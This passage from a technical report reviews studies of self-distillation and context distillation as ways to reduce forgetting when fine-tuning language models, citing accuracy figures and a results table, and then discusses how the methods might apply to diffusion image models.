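Models trained with self-distillation learned more and forgot almost nothing. The method in the third row is closer to the distillation in earlier sections, because its teacher is the old model and its prompts cover general topics. It recovered between 45% and 81% of what fine-tuning had lost. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation but not with fine-tuning.

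Part of the benefit came from training on text the student wrote itself. On tool use, training on answers written by the prompted teacher beat ordinary fine-tuning but fell short of the full method. The full method needed about 2.5 times the computation of fine-tuning and four times the training time. Students also learned to write phrases such as "Based on the text...", which make sense only for a teacher with a text in its prompt. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this.

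The method needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On the science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model scored lower with the method than with fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-parameter model scored seven points higher with the method.

### Where student text goes wrong

When a student model knows nothing about a subject, the text it generates on that subject is nonsense, and a teacher model's feedback on that text is of little use. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three models on news from after their training cutoff. The models answered only 6% to 10% of new questions correctly when trained on student-generated text, compared with 36% to 48% after fine-tuning. Training on student-generated text also gave the best scores on general tests, but mainly because the models had learned so little.

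Zhu and colleagues kept the prompted teacher but replaced the student's answer with the correct one from the dataset. Accuracy rose to between 38% and 46%, and general scores were usually slightly higher than with fine-tuning. Penalizing departures from the original model did not reproduce the gain in new knowledge, and spreading a little probability evenly over all tokens did not match the method on tool use. The benefit seems to come from which alternatives the teacher gives higher probability.

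This seems to conflict with the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, who taught a model new facts with text written by the student. Their model reached 89% strict accuracy on questions about natural disasters in 2025, compared with 80% for fine-tuning on question-answer pairs and 9% for training on the articles alone. On indirect questions it scored 98% against 80%. Two differences between the studies could have contributed to the conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues gave their teacher both the article and the answer in its prompt, and accuracy fell to 75% with the article alone. They also tuned each method separately, while Zhu and colleagues used the same main training settings for all three.

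A second problem is that the teacher in these methods changes during training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that using the latest student as teacher made training unstable, because small fluctuations in the student fed back into its own training. With the original model frozen as teacher, training was stable but the student learned less. They therefore used a moving average of the student's past weights. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models such a teacher as a mixture of old and new behaviour. The example in the prompt shifts the balance between the two, and the averaging keeps the target from moving too fast.

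Even an averaged teacher can fail over several tasks. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. They compared a similar form of self-distillation, whose teacher sees feedback in its prompt, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards whole answers. With a frozen teacher, self-distillation at first scored 56.4% on mathematics, against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, barely above the original model's, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with the original model's 48.9%. With an averaged teacher, which moved 5% of the way towards the student at each update, the model collapsed during the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

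In mathematics training, copying the student into the teacher at intervals and freezing the teacher in between raised the average score over five tests to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% for a teacher frozen throughout and 65.3% for the 5% moving average. Wang and colleagues do not establish that this method prevents the collapse over four tasks.

So training a student on its own text does not by itself prevent forgetting. *OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) held the training method fixed and varied the teacher, while each student wrote its own solutions to mathematics problems. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a teacher trained by reinforcement learning raised the student's mathematics score by 14.2 points and its general score by 0.8. A teacher fine-tuned on worked solutions raised the mathematics score by 13.0 points but lowered the general score by 4.1. The untuned 8-billion-parameter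 Qwen3 had higher general scores than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, yet using it as the teacher lowered that student's general score from 49.8 to 47.1.

### Distilling new documents

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) distils directly from documents such as news articles and company records, which come without questions or worked answers. The method splits each document at several sentence boundaries. At each split, the teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, is given all the text before the next sentence, while the student is given only that sentence. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the sentence's tokens, which it can do only by absorbing information from the earlier text. Neither model has to generate text, so this is much faster than having either one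 write answers.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 after training on 5,000 invented news stories. For the last three rows, Padmanabhan and colleagues chose the learning rate at which the model learned the most while losing no more than about five points on any of the three old skills.

| Method | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
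| Before training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning, tuned for new facts only | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuning, limited forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Earlier context distillation, with generated text | 32.1 | 79.4 | 49.2 | 82.3 |
| Split documents | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

A lower learning rate was enough to prevent most of the forgetting in fine-tuning, but models trained on split documents learned more for a similar loss of old skills. Across four models and two collections of documents, training on split documents always led to the most learning of the three methods held to that limit.

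Fine-tuning did the most damage to skills that models acquire late in their development, such as following instructions. In three of the four models, the more a skill had improved after the first stage of training, the more fine-tuning weakened it (correlations of 0.83 to 0.98). Tests of general ability that leave out these skills could miss most of the harm.

When the trainer has prompts and answers for the new task, the prompts can serve as distillation inputs. *SelfAug* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on the correct answers while making it match the original model's predictions for the prompt tokens. Because the two losses apply to different tokens, this avoids the conflicting targets that arise when a diffusion student distils on the new task's images. After training on question answering with retrieved documents, the model scored 62.1% on instruction following, compared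 with 48.8% for LoRA alone and 71.9% for the original model. *SelfAug* also slightly improved performance on the new task. Replaying prompts and answers generated by the model gave an instruction-following score of 58.0% and reduced performance on the new task.

### From text back to images

Keeping prompts and regenerating outputs can be applied directly to text-to-image models, and L²DM already does this for concepts a user has added. Good coverage matters there too. Xu and colleagues found that forgetting correlated more consistently with changes in the model's predictions on other subjects than with changes on the mathematics it was learning. Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that change on the training documents did not reliably indicate forgetting. More change went with more forgetting on the news stories but mostly with less on a set of medical documents, though they had only six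 data points in each case. Monitoring the distillation loss on a few convenient inputs is likely to be similarly unreliable when training image models.

Matching predictions probably improves on replaying outputs more for images than for left-to-right text, because it avoids a sampler error that left-to-right text does not have. Masked diffusion language models fall in between. When they fill in several tokens at once, they sample each one independently of the others, so their text can contain combinations to which the model would otherwise assign low probability.

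Self-distillation from a prompt depends more on text, because the model must be able to read an example or a document and immediately act on it. To teach itself this way, an image model would first have to accept reference pictures and imitate them well, and most of the diffusion models in this report take at most a label or a short prompt.

Student-generated inputs are a doubtful choice for preserving image classes, because a student that has stopped drawing boots will not produce the noisy boots that the teacher needs to correct it. Updating the teacher to follow the student is also risky, since the teacher would forget what the student forgets. Such a teacher can be useful for learning a new skill, but a teacher meant to preserve old images has to stay as it was before the new task began.
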